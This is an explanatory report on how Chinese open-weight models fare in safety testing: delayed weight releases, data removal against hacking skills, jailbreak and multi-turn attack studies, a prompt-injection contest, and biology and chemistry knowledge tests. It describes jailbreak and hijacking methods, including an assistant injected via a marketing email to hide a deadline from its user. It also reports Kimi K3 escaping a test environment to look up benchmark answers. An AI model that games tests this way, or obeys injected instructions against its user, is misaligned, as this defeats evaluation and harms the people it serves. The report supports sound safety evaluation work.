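System-level safeguards usually don't come with a downloaded model, but Alibaba has also published the weights of its filter, Qwen3Guard. A school that runs Qwen on its own server can therefore add the filter at little cost, though a criminal can leave it out. Alibaba's tests of Qwen3Guard measure how accurately the filter sorts text, not how often an unfiltered Qwen model answers dangerous requests.

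### Z.ai's delay of GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks. The company said it needed time to test and strengthen the safeguards because the model had become so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, told Baptista and Chen that he knew of no Chinese laboratory that had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying open weights.

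Z.ai's reason for delaying the release of its weights was newer than the practice of delaying them. *The Chinese lab getting serious about AI safety* (Inferential Gap, 2026) reports that Moonshot had waited 11 days after making Kimi K3 available on its own services before publishing the weights. Z.ai waited only three days longer.

Z.ai's figures show why it is concerned. The table compares GLM-5.3 with its predecessor and with Mythos 5, a version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 that has no cybersecurity safeguards and is available only to vetted organisations.

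| Test, as reported by Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: finding and confirming flaws | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench: turning known flaws into attacks | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym: attack tasks completed in two hours | 29 | 105 | 181 |
| ExploitGym: attack tasks completed in six hours | 39 | 130 | 247 |

GLM-5.3 improved only modestly at finding software flaws, where its predecessor was already strong, but improved greatly at exploiting them. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai wrote in the model card that cyber skills had developed faster than it expected and had grown most "further up the exploitation chain". Misuse also becomes more likely at that stage, because a working attack can do damage immediately, whereas a list of flaws helps people repair software.

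Two of the protections that Z.ai said it had added, request screening and a monitor that reads the model's reasoning, run only on its own service. When people run the model themselves, the company relies on what it calls "deep safety alignment", which is further training meant to make the model reject malicious tasks while still helping with bug fixing, security teaching and authorised testing.

Z.ai opened access to GLM-5.3 in stages. Subscribers to its coding products could use the model immediately, while selected security partners tested it in controlled settings. Z.ai planned to open access to other companies' software next, and then to release the weights. It also planned to limit the most sensitive cyber functions to verified users. That limit seems unlikely to hold once the weights are published, because only the model's trained refusals would then keep unverified users from those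 functions.

Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 on 28 August. IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, quotes the company as saying that it had added two weeks of comprehensive safety evaluation before the release. The licence also requires any organisation with annual revenue above $10 billion to pass a security review before offering GLM-5.3 to others as a model service. This covers the largest cloud companies, which could make the model available to many users, but not small firms or criminal groups. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai published a smaller related model, GLM-5.3 Flash, under the permissive MIT licence, which has no such condition.

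The delay could have let Z.ai find weak points in the trained refusals and let defenders repair flaws before attackers had the model. To help defenders, Z.ai offered a free service that scans open-source projects. It also set up a public record of more than 2,400 flaws that its models had found, over 1,000 of them rated critical or high. Outsiders can check the entries as the software's maintainers disclose and repair the flaws, which is unusual among the company's claims.

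Two weeks is a short time for either job, however. Inferential Gap argues that Z.ai should not have fixed a date in advance, because a bad test result in the second week would have forced the company to break its promise or publish anyway. Thinking Machines Lab, an American developer, has said that its own stages need not end in publishing the weights, and that each step depends on what it learns about the model.

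Z.ai also did not say whether its evaluation would test the model after changes to its weights. It acknowledged that no developer can control every later change to public weights, and researchers have shown that removing trained refusals is cheap, so a thorough evaluation would test the model both before and after such changes. Two weeks of work on refusals could reduce casual misuse but do very little to stop a skilled attacker, and testing only the original model would not show this. Later tests by CAISI and Anthropic give a better idea of how well the refusals worked.

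By contrast, Z.ai describes its capability tests precisely. The model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026), gives the settings for its coding benchmarks, such as how much text the model could read and how many runs Z.ai averaged. Z.ai also explains why it replaced a faulty check for cheating in one benchmark. An outsider would need this level of detail to repeat a safety test.

Z.ai signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in 2024, promising to assess severe risks and publish how it would handle them. A tracker that Inferential Gap cites found no evidence by the February 2025 deadline that Z.ai had carried out any of the five main parts. The company also published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. In July 2026, co-founder Tang Jie told staff that Z.ai planned to spend about 10 billion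 yuan ($1.5 billion) on interpretability, the study of how models work internally. That would be a very large sum for this field.

### Moonshot's removal of hacking data

Moonshot tried to prevent Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026, from learning some cyber skills, rather than teaching it to refuse. The company removed cyber-related data from the training corpus and from the practice environments it used for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving a score. It kept the general coding material. Its stated aim was to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

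Moonshot then compared K3.1 Pro with a similar version trained without the cuts. Both tried to find and exploit real software flaws in a controlled environment. The version without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and K3.1 Pro solved 81.0%. Their predecessor, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%, and DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, also an open model, solved 85.7% on the same test (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

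Comparing K3.1 Pro with a similar uncut version is a strength of Moonshot's test, because the difference of 9.5 percentage points is a direct estimate of the cuts' effect. A comparison with K3 alone could not have isolated that effect, since K3.1 Pro also had far more training of other kinds.

The cuts had a small effect compared with the overall rise. The score rose 47.7 points from K3 to its successor and would have risen 57.2 without the cuts, so they prevented about a sixth of the increase. The effect looks larger when measured by failures, since the cuts doubled the share of unsolved tasks from 9.5% to 19%. But a user who runs the model at home can retry a failed task, so the practical loss may be smaller than the difference in scores.

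The cuts may have had a limited effect for two reasons. Exploiting a flaw depends heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot deliberately kept. K3.1 Pro is also a further-trained version of K3, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, so it probably started with whatever K3 had already learned about hacking.

Even so, the scores fit Moonshot's stated aim. On its test, the uncut version would have beaten V4.1-Flash, while the released one scored below it. The company could therefore say it had not published the most capable open hacking model. But that standard becomes easier to meet each time a competitor releases a stronger model. K3.1 Pro could still solve more than twice as many of the tasks as a model Moonshot had published three months earlier.

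Moonshot has not published the test, which limits what outsiders can conclude from it. They don't know how many tasks it included, so they can't tell how likely it is that the 9.5-point difference is due to chance. With 100 tasks, and treating the two results as independent, the difference would have a standard error of about 4.9 points, and chance would be a barely plausible explanation. With 400 tasks, the standard error would be about 2.4 points, and chance would be very unlikely. Outsiders also can't check whether the tasks resemble real attacks or whether the model solved them as intended. The last concern is reasonable because K3 had attracted attention in August for escaping a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online.

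The score measures how much the model can do when it attempts a task, not how often it refuses. A model that scored 81% could decline most malicious requests or hardly any. Outside tests of K3.1 Pro's resistance to attack cover refusals separately.

Removing data from training has one advantage over teaching a model to refuse. A trained refusal can leave the skill in the weights, so someone who removes the refusal gets the skill back. If the model never learned the skill, an attacker would have to find suitable material and train the model on it, which takes expensive hardware for a model of about three trillion parameters. Moonshot's result suggests that removing data can work to some degree, but that keeping hacking skills near K3's level would require much deeper cuts, probably with some loss of coding ability.

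Moonshot may have had legal as well as safety reasons. A week before the announcement, China had proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of AI tools for discovering vulnerabilities.

### Public tests by other Chinese organisations

Chinese research groups have tested for some of the dangers that the filing omits. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, published a roughly 100-page assessment of about 20 Chinese and Western models, including versions of DeepSeek and Qwen. Its findings resembled those of Western laboratories, according to the newsletter Import AI.

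The laboratory sorted its results into three zones. Green meant that ordinary precautions were enough, yellow called for stronger safeguards and limited deployment, and red meant that development or deployment should stop. No model was placed in the red zone. Every model was green for cyberattacks and most were yellow for persuasion. In biology and chemistry, the laboratory could not rule out yellow for most models. The cyber result is now badly out of date, because the tested models are more than a year older than GLM-5.3, whose cyber skills Z.ai itself considered a reason to delay releasing the weights.

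Concordia AI has run a public risk-monitoring platform since November 2025. Its first report covered 50 models from 15 companies in China, the United States and Europe, in four areas: cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control. For each area, Concordia AI combines a model's benchmark scores for capability and safety into a single risk index. The highest indices had risen over the previous year. The index is useful for following trends, but a weak model that never refuses dangerous requests can have a lower index than a strong model that usually refuses them. A reader who wants to know how often a particular model complies with such requests needs the separate scores.

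The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government-affiliated think tank, has tested models since April 2024 but mostly withholds their names. In July 2025, it rated 15 models: two from DeepSeek, nine from Alibaba's Qwen family and four from Z.ai, then known as Zhipu. According to the newsletter ChinAI, it rated the risk "controllable" for one model, low for three and medium for nine. The remaining two presumably had higher risk. The totals do not show which company's models did worst, so they are of little use to someone choosing between Qwen and Z.ai's GLM.

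CAICT's published results also cover less than its tests do. The full benchmark has included questions about whether a model seeks power or is hostile to humanity, but ChinAI found that the update for the first quarter of 2025 covered only hallucination, the tendency to state false things as fact. In July 2026, Chinese authorities began building another AI safety benchmark in response to concerns that include data leaks and hallucinations, according to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026).

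## How well do the models resist jailbreaks and hijacking?

Recent Chinese open-weight models refuse most direct harmful requests, although GLM-5.2 is weaker in biology. Most of the models comply when an attacker uses a jailbreak. Results on hijacking vary more. Attackers easily misdirected agents built on DeepSeek's 2025 models, while GLM-5.2 withstood every ready-made attack CAISI tried in July 2026. American models have usually done better, but not all of them and not in every test.

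### Cisco's first test of DeepSeek R1

In January 2025, Cisco and researchers at the University of Pennsylvania tested DeepSeek R1 and several comparison models on 50 requests picked at random from HarmBench, a public set of 400. For each request, an automated program searched for a jailbreak that would make the model comply, and the score was the share of requests for which it found one. The whole test cost less than $50. The results are now out of date, because DeepSeek has since replaced R1 several times and the comparison models are just as old.

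The program succeeded with all 50 requests on R1. Its success rate was 96% on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and 26% on OpenAI's o1-preview, according to TechRadar's *DeepSeek ‘incredibly vulnerable’ to attacks, research claims*. The rate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 36%, according to Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals*. TechRadar also gives a rate of 86% for "GPT 1.5 Pro", a model that does not exist. The name seems to combine GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the other two of the six models that SecurityWeek lists as tested by Cisco. The 86% is probably GPT-4o's, because readers who commented on Cisco's post took its chart to show GPT-4o close to Llama. Every model except R1, including Gemini 1.5 Pro, had a rate below 100%.

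Cisco used 50 requests, so each one is worth two percentage points. R1 and Llama differed by two requests, which could easily be chance, while R1 and o1-preview differed by 37, which is too large a gap to be chance. Cisco's data are enough to separate models that complied almost every time from models that often resisted, but not to rank the models within either group.

The 100% also means only that R1 complied with each of the 50 requests at least once, so it may have refused some of the harmful messages it received. The 50 answers weren't necessarily all dangerous, either. According to SecurityWeek, HarmBench covers copyright violations and harassment as well as chemical weapons and cybercrime, and Cisco checked whether R1 went along with a request, not whether its answer would have worked.

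Cisco's results give little support to its suggestion that DeepSeek's low-cost training methods, including reinforcement learning, might have damaged the model's safety. OpenAI's o1-preview, also a reasoning model, had the lowest rate of successful jailbreaks in the test, while Llama 3.1, which is not a reasoning model, did almost as badly as R1. Cisco had no version of R1 trained another way for comparison, so it could not rule out that DeepSeek had put little work into refusals.

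### CAISI's tests of three DeepSeek models

CAISI's September 2025 study covered R1, the updated R1-0528, and V3.1. It compared them with the American models GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss (which also has open weights) from OpenAI, and Opus 4 from Anthropic.

For the jailbreak test, CAISI combined openly malicious requests with a common jailbreaking technique that an attacker could have found without any special skill. R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, responded to 94% of these requests, compared with 8% for the American models, according to NIST.

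Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, gives slightly different figures from the same study. DeepSeek's models produced detailed answers about phishing, malware and other restricted subjects in 95–100% of tests with public jailbreaks, while the American models complied in 5–12%. The 94% figure falls just outside that range, so the two sets of figures presumably cover different models or requests, but the gap between the DeepSeek and American models is too large to depend on the exact sample.

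CAISI ran the DeepSeek models from downloaded weights, so these rates apply to private copies without the filter that DeepSeek uses on its own chatbot.

In the hijacking test, which used a simulated environment, agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents based on the American frontier models. The hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and passed on users' login details.

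A ratio of 12 could mean 12% against 1% or 60% against 5%, so it does not show how often an attack worked. Ticong gives one pair of actual rates. The original R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the American models. That ratio of about nine is consistent with an average of 12 for R1-0528 but does not confirm it, because it covers one type of attack on a different DeepSeek model. The 37% is more useful to someone considering giving an R1 agent access to a mailbox, because it means that more than a third of such attacks could lead the agent to try to leak the codes.

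Retraining may fix part of the problem. Ticong mentions DeepSeek-R1-Safe, a version of R1 that Huawei developed with Zhejiang University. Huawei says it blocks nearly all common threats and resists jailbreaks better, but this is the developer's own claim. Retraining also doesn't protect people who download the ordinary R1.

CAISI did not follow up these results when it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in spring 2026. That CAISI evaluation covers only capability and cost.

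### Long conversations

*Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025), a Cisco study, tested eight open-weight models, three of them Chinese, against an attacker who holds a whole conversation with the model and changes approach after each refusal. Cisco's 2025 test of R1 and CAISI's jailbreak test both counted answers to harmful requests, but neither showed how models respond to this kind of attack.

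They first sent each model 1,024 single prompts, drawn at random from Cisco's private collection, and tried each prompt once. They then ran conversations that averaged five to ten turns, in which OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the attacker's messages and adapted them to the replies. These attacks had 96 harmful aims, such as stealing data or spreading misinformation, and used five broad approaches, including role play and gradual escalation.

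| Model | Developer | Single prompt | Long conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large-2 | Mistral | 21.97% | 92.78% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | Meta | 16.70% | 87.02% |
| Qwen3-32B | Alibaba | 12.70% | 86.18% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | DeepSeek | 18.07% | 79.65% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 6.35% | 54.20% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Z.ai | 7.42% | 48.36% |
| GPT-OSS-20b | OpenAI | 6.35% | 39.66% |
| Gemma-3-1B | Google | 15.33% | 25.86% |

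Attacks on every model succeeded more often in conversation than with single prompts. Chang and colleagues describe the increase as between two and ten times, although their figures range from 1.7 times for Gemma to 8.5 times for Phi-4. Qwen3-32B had the largest absolute rise in attack success rate, at 73 percentage points. Its rate was lower than those of DeepSeek, Llama and Gemma on single prompts, but in conversation only Mistral and Llama had higher rates.

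The attacker's five approaches had similar success rates against Qwen, from 82% to 89%. The rates against GLM-4.5-Air were also similar to one another but much lower, from 46% to 50%. This suggests that the models differed in their general vulnerability, and that no single approach explains the results.

Single-prompt attacks succeeded about equally often against the three Chinese models (12.7% on average) and the other five (13.3%). Attacks spread over a conversation succeeded 71% of the time on average against the Chinese models and 60% against the others, but the rates varied far more within each group than between the two. The other five include a model from Mistral, a French company, so this is not a comparison of Chinese and American models.

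Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. Chang and colleagues report 499 conversations "across all models" but not the number for each model. If they divided them evenly, each model had about 62, and the standard error for Qwen would be over four percentage points. The difference between Qwen and Llama would then be too small to distinguish from chance. The 38-point difference between Qwen and GLM-4.5-Air would still be about five times its standard error.

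GPT-3.5 Turbo also judged whether the attacks it had written succeeded. It was already an old model in 2025 and could have made mistakes in both roles. As an attacker, it probably achieved less than a stronger model or a skilled person would have. As a judge, it may have counted vague answers as harmful, and Chang and colleagues warn of false positives and negatives. Gemma's rate may be low partly because the model has only a billion parameters and was sometimes not capable enough to produce harmful material.

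Chang and colleagues link the results to the developers' priorities. They note that the technical reports from Alibaba and DeepSeek did not discuss safety, whereas Z.ai tested GLM-4.5 on safety benchmarks and acknowledged room for improvement. This is consistent with how the three Chinese models ranked, but three models are too few to establish a cause.

DeepSeek V3.1's 18% on single prompts isn't evidence of a large improvement on R1's 100% ten months earlier, because the tests were different. Cisco's program searched for an attack that would work on each request to R1, while the V3.1 test tried each prompt only once. V3.1 is also a different model from R1.

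Closed models have the same weakness. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) repeated the comparison on 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that attacks succeeded in 7.9% to 88.3% of long conversations and with 2.2% to 64.9% of single prompts, depending on the model. In long conversations, the worst closed model was about as vulnerable as Qwen3-32B, while the best did far better than any open-weight model in the earlier study. As before, models that did well on single prompts did not always do well in conversation.

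### A public hijacking contest

The largest hijacking test of Chinese models was a contest with $40,000 in prizes that Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran in late 2025. UK AISI and several American laboratories sponsored it. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models, and 8,648 attempts succeeded. The Chinese models were Qwen3 VL 235B, DeepSeek V3.1 and Kimi K2 Thinking.

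To succeed, an attack had to make the agent carry out a specific harmful action and, in nearly all the scenarios, give no sign of this in its reply to the user. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. Hidden instructions in a marketing email lead the assistant to mark a message about an important deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. The user sees an ordinary list of emails and misses the deadline.

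Gray Swan asked the companies to switch off any filters around their models, so its contest comes closer than CAISI's tests to comparing the models themselves. Gray Swan also hid the models' names from the attackers, so they could not deliberately concentrate on Chinese or American models.

Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5% of attempts, and most often against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5%. The rate for Kimi K2 Thinking was 4.8%. Gemini did especially badly on tasks that involved operating a computer through screenshots, which Kimi and DeepSeek could not attempt because they don't process images, but it would have come last even without those tasks. Kimi, a Chinese model, resisted attacks better than Gemini, a leading American model with similar ability on a science test. The Claude and GPT models did clearly better than both.

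These percentages look low because most attempts fail while an attacker is still experimenting. But at least one attack worked against DeepSeek V3.1 in every scenario. Against Claude Opus 4.5, about 12,000 attempts produced at least one success in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%). If each of those attempts had had the same independent 0.5% chance of working, attackers would have succeeded in about 80% of the scenarios, so Opus seems to have been harder to attack in some situations than in others.

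Dziemian and colleagues then replayed 2,679 successful attacks against all the models, skipping the screenshot tasks for models that could not process images. Qwen3 VL was the most vulnerable, with 53% of the attacks working, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 30% for Kimi K2 Thinking and 2.5% for Claude Opus 4.5. The set included 276 attacks that had originally succeeded against Qwen. Even if all of them worked again, removing them would leave Qwen's rate at about 48%.

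None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen worked on Claude Opus 4.5, and only 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, so an attacker who can defeat the most resistant models has a good chance against the rest. Practising on a downloaded copy of Qwen costs little and leaves no record with Alibaba, but it seems to be poor preparation for attacking Claude.

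The rates don't predict how often hijacking happens outside the contest, because the attackers could read the conversation in advance and knew exactly which action they had to cause. A real attacker would often have to guess. The 50 most active people were also responsible for about 88% of the activity in the contest. The partners had an interest in the outcome. Anthropic, whose models did best, proposed the contest, and Gray Swan gives partner laboratories the attacks on their own models, which they can use to improve later ones. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot were not partners.

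Gray Swan has since repeated the contest several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The newer rounds matter because every Chinese model in the published results has a successor.

### Has a government tested Qwen?

No government institute appears to have published its own test of how well a Qwen model resists jailbreaks or hijacking. The Gray Swan contest comes closest. Staff from CAISI and UK AISI co-wrote the paper, UK AISI helped design the scenarios, and both institutes receive the full data. But a private company ran the contest, and CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* gives no separate result for Qwen.

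CAISI has used Qwen models for other purposes, including the political questions in its Kimi K2 Thinking evaluation and a study of cheating. NIST reports that CAISI checked whether models had solved any of 40 hacking exercises by looking up the answers online, and found no such case for Alibaba's QwQ. In China, the government-affiliated CAICT rated nine Qwen models in 2025 but did not publish their individual ratings.

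There is little evidence on Qwen for such a widely known family of models. It comes from one security firm's study of a medium-sized model and one contest entry, and Qwen was among the weaker models in both. Neither result shows how well Alibaba's 2026 models would resist these attacks.

### Visible reasoning and other languages

R1 and many later Chinese models write out their reasoning before they give a final answer, and anyone who runs the weights can read it. A model could work through a harmful request in its reasoning and then refuse in the final answer. A grader that reads only the final answer would record a refusal, even though the user would already have the harmful information from the reasoning.

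It is hard to tell from the published rates how often harmful detail appears in a model's reasoning. Cisco's two studies of open-weight models and CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 give no separate figure for it. In the Gray Swan contest, the graders deliberately ignored the reasoning because they wanted to know what an ordinary user would notice. DeepSeek V3.1 and Qwen3 VL took part with reasoning switched off, so the contest could not have measured leaks from them even if the graders had counted reasoning.

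Reasoning may also help a model resist. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed the successful attacks, 30% worked on Kimi K2 Thinking and 35% on the version of K2 without reasoning. The difference is probably not due to chance, because they replayed about 2,450 attacks, although many were close copies of one another. But Moonshot trained the two versions differently, so the extra training could explain the difference just as well as the reasoning.

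The evidence is also weak on how language affects the models' resistance to attacks. Chang and colleagues list attacks in other languages among the subjects that still need research. In the Gray Swan contest, attackers sometimes switched languages to get past a model, and 1.9% of those attempts worked, compared with 4.3% for the most successful type of attack. Mixing languages was therefore not an especially good tactic, but this result does not show whether Qwen or DeepSeek is safer for someone who uses it entirely in Chinese.

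### GLM-5.2 and the ready-made attacks

CAISI's July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2 reports the best result so far for a Chinese model in resisting hijacking. CAISI placed the model in a simulated office with invented emails, calendar events and documents. Attackers had four possible goals and could hide their instructions in any of the three types of data. CAISI tried 31 public attacks, chose the most effective one for each of the 12 combinations of goal and data type, and ran it on new scenarios. None of the chosen attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

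A perfect score can be partly luck, and Z.ai may have trained GLM-5.2 on the same public attacks or similar ones.

GLM-5.2 also withstood more rounds of CAISI's tailored attacks than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the closed American ones. This part of the test was much narrower, with one attacker goal, one place to hide the attack and five separate runs. The tailored attacks better show how a model would hold up against a determined attacker, while the 31 public attacks are closer to what an ordinary user might encounter.

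The other open-weight models were DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6. CAISI charts their rates and concludes that GLM-5.2 is "probably" more robust than both. The American models may have done better than GLM-5.2 partly because of their developers' filters, but filters can't explain why GLM-5.2 did better than DeepSeek and Kimi, since CAISI ran all three without any.

Ubicloud, a cloud company, tested DeepSeek and Kimi models on public benchmarks. On resistance to hijacking, where 100 is a perfect score, Kimi K2.6 scored 99.8, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 100 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 59. This suggests that Kimi's developer, Moonshot, had largely dealt with well-known attacks by 2026 and that DeepSeek had not. However, the sample was small, with only ten scenarios from one of the two benchmarks.

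GLM-5.2 was moderately resistant to public jailbreaks. In CAISI's tests on cyberattacks and biology, the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. It refused openly malicious cyber requests much more firmly than sensitive biology requests.

F5, an American company that sells AI security, ranked GLM-5.2 fourth of 31 models for capability but 24th for security. This result and CAISI's more favorable one can both be right, because CAISI compared GLM-5.2 mainly with two other Chinese models and a few leading American ones, whereas F5 ranked it in a much larger group. F5 also gives each model a single overall security rank, so a model could resist hijacking well and still rank low because of other weaknesses.

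### What changed between R1 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

The models have improved most clearly at refusing direct harmful requests. In Ubicloud's tests of such requests, Kimi K2.6 scored 98.1 out of 100, almost the same as Claude Opus 4.8, a leading closed model, at 98.5. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 84.4.

Resistance to known hijacking attacks has improved too, though unevenly. In September 2025, agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were far easier to hijack than agents based on American models. Less than a year later, CAISI could not hijack GLM-5.2 with any public attack. The developers and tests were different, so these results do not show that DeepSeek improved. Ubicloud's score for V4 Pro suggests that DeepSeek's progress was limited.

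Resistance to jailbreaks has changed much less. In May 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro's safeguards failed in 98–100% of tests in every high-risk area, according to *Security Stress Test* (2026) from FAR.AI, an AI safety research group. Even allowing for differences between the tests, that is no better than the failure rates of 100% for R1 in Cisco's test and 94% for R1-0528 in CAISI's. Yet V4 Pro scored 93.5 out of 100 on Ubicloud's jailbreak benchmark. A company choosing a model could reasonably have concluded from that score that DeepSeek had solved the problem.

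Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in autumn 2026, has an even wider gap between its ordinary behaviour and its behaviour under attack. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, found that it complied with 0.3% of harmful requests when they asked directly and with up to 99.4% under one simple attack. Moonshot has evidently trained the model to recognise harmful requests, but its refusals did not hold under this attack. A tester who only asked direct questions would have rated K3.1 Pro among the safest models available.

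## Do the models withhold dangerous biological and chemical knowledge?

In February 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told *ChinaTalk*, a newsletter and podcast about China, that DeepSeek's model "did the worst of basically any model we'd ever tested" in Anthropic's bioweapons testing (Schneider, 2025). Anthropic tests whether models can produce information about bioweapons that is hard to find on Google or in textbooks. Amodei said DeepSeek's model had no blocks at all against generating such information.

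Amodei did not say which DeepSeek model Anthropic tested, how many questions it used or how any model scored. Anthropic does not appear to have published those details since, so nobody outside the company can check his claim. He also had reasons to stress the result, because DeepSeek was a new competitor and he used the same interview to argue for tighter limits on chip exports to China. Still, the claim may well be right, since Cisco and CAISI also found weak refusals in DeepSeek's 2025 models.

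In the same interview, Amodei said he did not think the models of the time were "literally dangerous in this way", though he thought they might become so in 2025 or 2026. A model without any blocks can still be harmless, because to help someone cause harm it must have dangerous knowledge, give it when asked, and get the person further than public sources would. CTC Sentinel (2026), the journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, calls this extra help "uplift" and points out that confident but wrong answers provide none.

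Amodei's remark about blocks was only about whether DeepSeek's model gave the information. Later tests show the leading Chinese models have expert-level knowledge and answer most high-risk biology questions. Researchers still disagree about how much the answers would help.

### What the models know

The best recent figures come from Reflection, an American developer that released its first open-weight model, Beam, in autumn 2026. For the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection evaluated 13 open-weight models, eight of them Chinese, on four biology tests from SecureBio, a non-profit that works on the risks of biotechnology. One of the tests, the Virology Capabilities Test, covers laboratory methods and what to do when an experiment goes wrong, but excludes explicitly hazardous material.

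| Test | Questions | Typical expert score | Scores of Chinese models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 107 | 21.1% | GLM-5.2 56.4%, DeepSeek V4 Pro 52%, Kimi K3 50.5% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 100 | Below 31% | GLM-5.2 60.7%, Kimi K3 60%, Qwen 3.8 Max 60% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 200 | Below 33% | Kimi K3 59.3%, Qwen 3.8 Max 59%, DeepSeek V4 Flash 47.7% |
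| World-Class Biology | 96 | Below 14% | Kimi K3 47.9%, Qwen 3.8 Max 43.4%, DeepSeek V4 Pro 38.2% |

Strict scoring partly explains the experts' low marks. Each virology question has between four and ten statements, and an answer earns credit only if it includes every correct statement and no others. Guessing at random on each statement would get a four-statement question right about 6% of the time (1/2⁴) and a ten-statement question about 0.1% of the time (1/2¹⁰), so a score above 50% is far better than chance.

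The differences between the Chinese models are much less certain. With 107 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of almost five percentage points, so GLM-5.2's lead over Kimi K3 in virology could be due to chance. The comparison with human experts is also rough, because they answered only questions matched to their own fields on the pathogen and molecular biology tests.

These scores measure knowledge, but a model can also score low because it refuses to answer. On the three multiple-choice tests, Reflection counted refusals as wrong answers. In an extreme case from OpenAI's study *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), the company's own open-weight model, gpt-oss, scored zero on one written biology test because it refused to answer. A further-trained version that no longer refused scored above human experts.

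That study also compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level. All the models were far worse than human experts at tasks such as finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. Fifteen months later, every model Reflection tested beat the experts' typical score on a test of practical work with human pathogens. The tests differ, so the results don't measure exactly how fast the models improved, but it is no longer safe to assume that models have the weakness OpenAI found in 2025.

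Reflection also gave the models software tools and ten DNA design tasks of a kind common in ordinary biology. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash passed on every attempt. Software checked the designs, and nobody built them in a laboratory.

Evidence on chemistry is thinner. Reflection tested the models on 408 public multiple-choice questions on knowledge related to chemical weapons. The test's writers had left out the most sensitive material. GLM-5.3 scored 78.2%, GLM-5.2 77.5% and Kimi K3 77%, against 25% for guessing. The three scores are too close to rank. Reflection measured which of the four answer letters each model gave the highest probability and did not ask for a written reply. Refusals therefore could not affect the scores, and the scores do not show whether the models would help someone who asked about chemical weapons. CAISI's safeguard tests of GLM-5.2 do not cover chemistry.

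### What the models give when asked

CAISI's July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2 included a private set of sensitive biology questions. GLM-5.2 answered fewer of them than DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6, but many more than the American models, whether or not CAISI used a public jailbreak. Its answers also contained more relevant detail than the American models' answers.

CAISI charts these results without giving exact rates or the number of questions, so readers can't work out how precise they are. As in CAISI's other safeguard tests, only the American models had their developers' filters, so readers can infer little from the gap about whether Z.ai trained its model to refuse as well as the American companies trained theirs.

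The jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed. CAISI does not explain why, but a jailbreak surrounds the question with other instructions, which could make the answer less focused on the subject. An attacker who used a jailbreak to get an answer might therefore have gained little. This is only limited reassurance, because GLM-5.2 answered many of the questions without a jailbreak.

CAISI scored answers for compliance and detail but not accuracy. GLM-5.2's results on SecureBio's tests suggest that many of its answers to CAISI's questions would be accurate, but the two sets of questions are different.

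Reflection's report gives firmer numbers on refusals, from another SecureBio test called BioTIER. BioTIER has 398 high-risk biology requests that a model should refuse and 144 harmless ones that it should answer. Muse Glimmer refused 77.1% of the high-risk requests, Beam 64.6% and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B 61.3%. The other ten models refused 35.9% or less. All eight Chinese models were in this group, including Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.3 and Qwen 3.8 Max.

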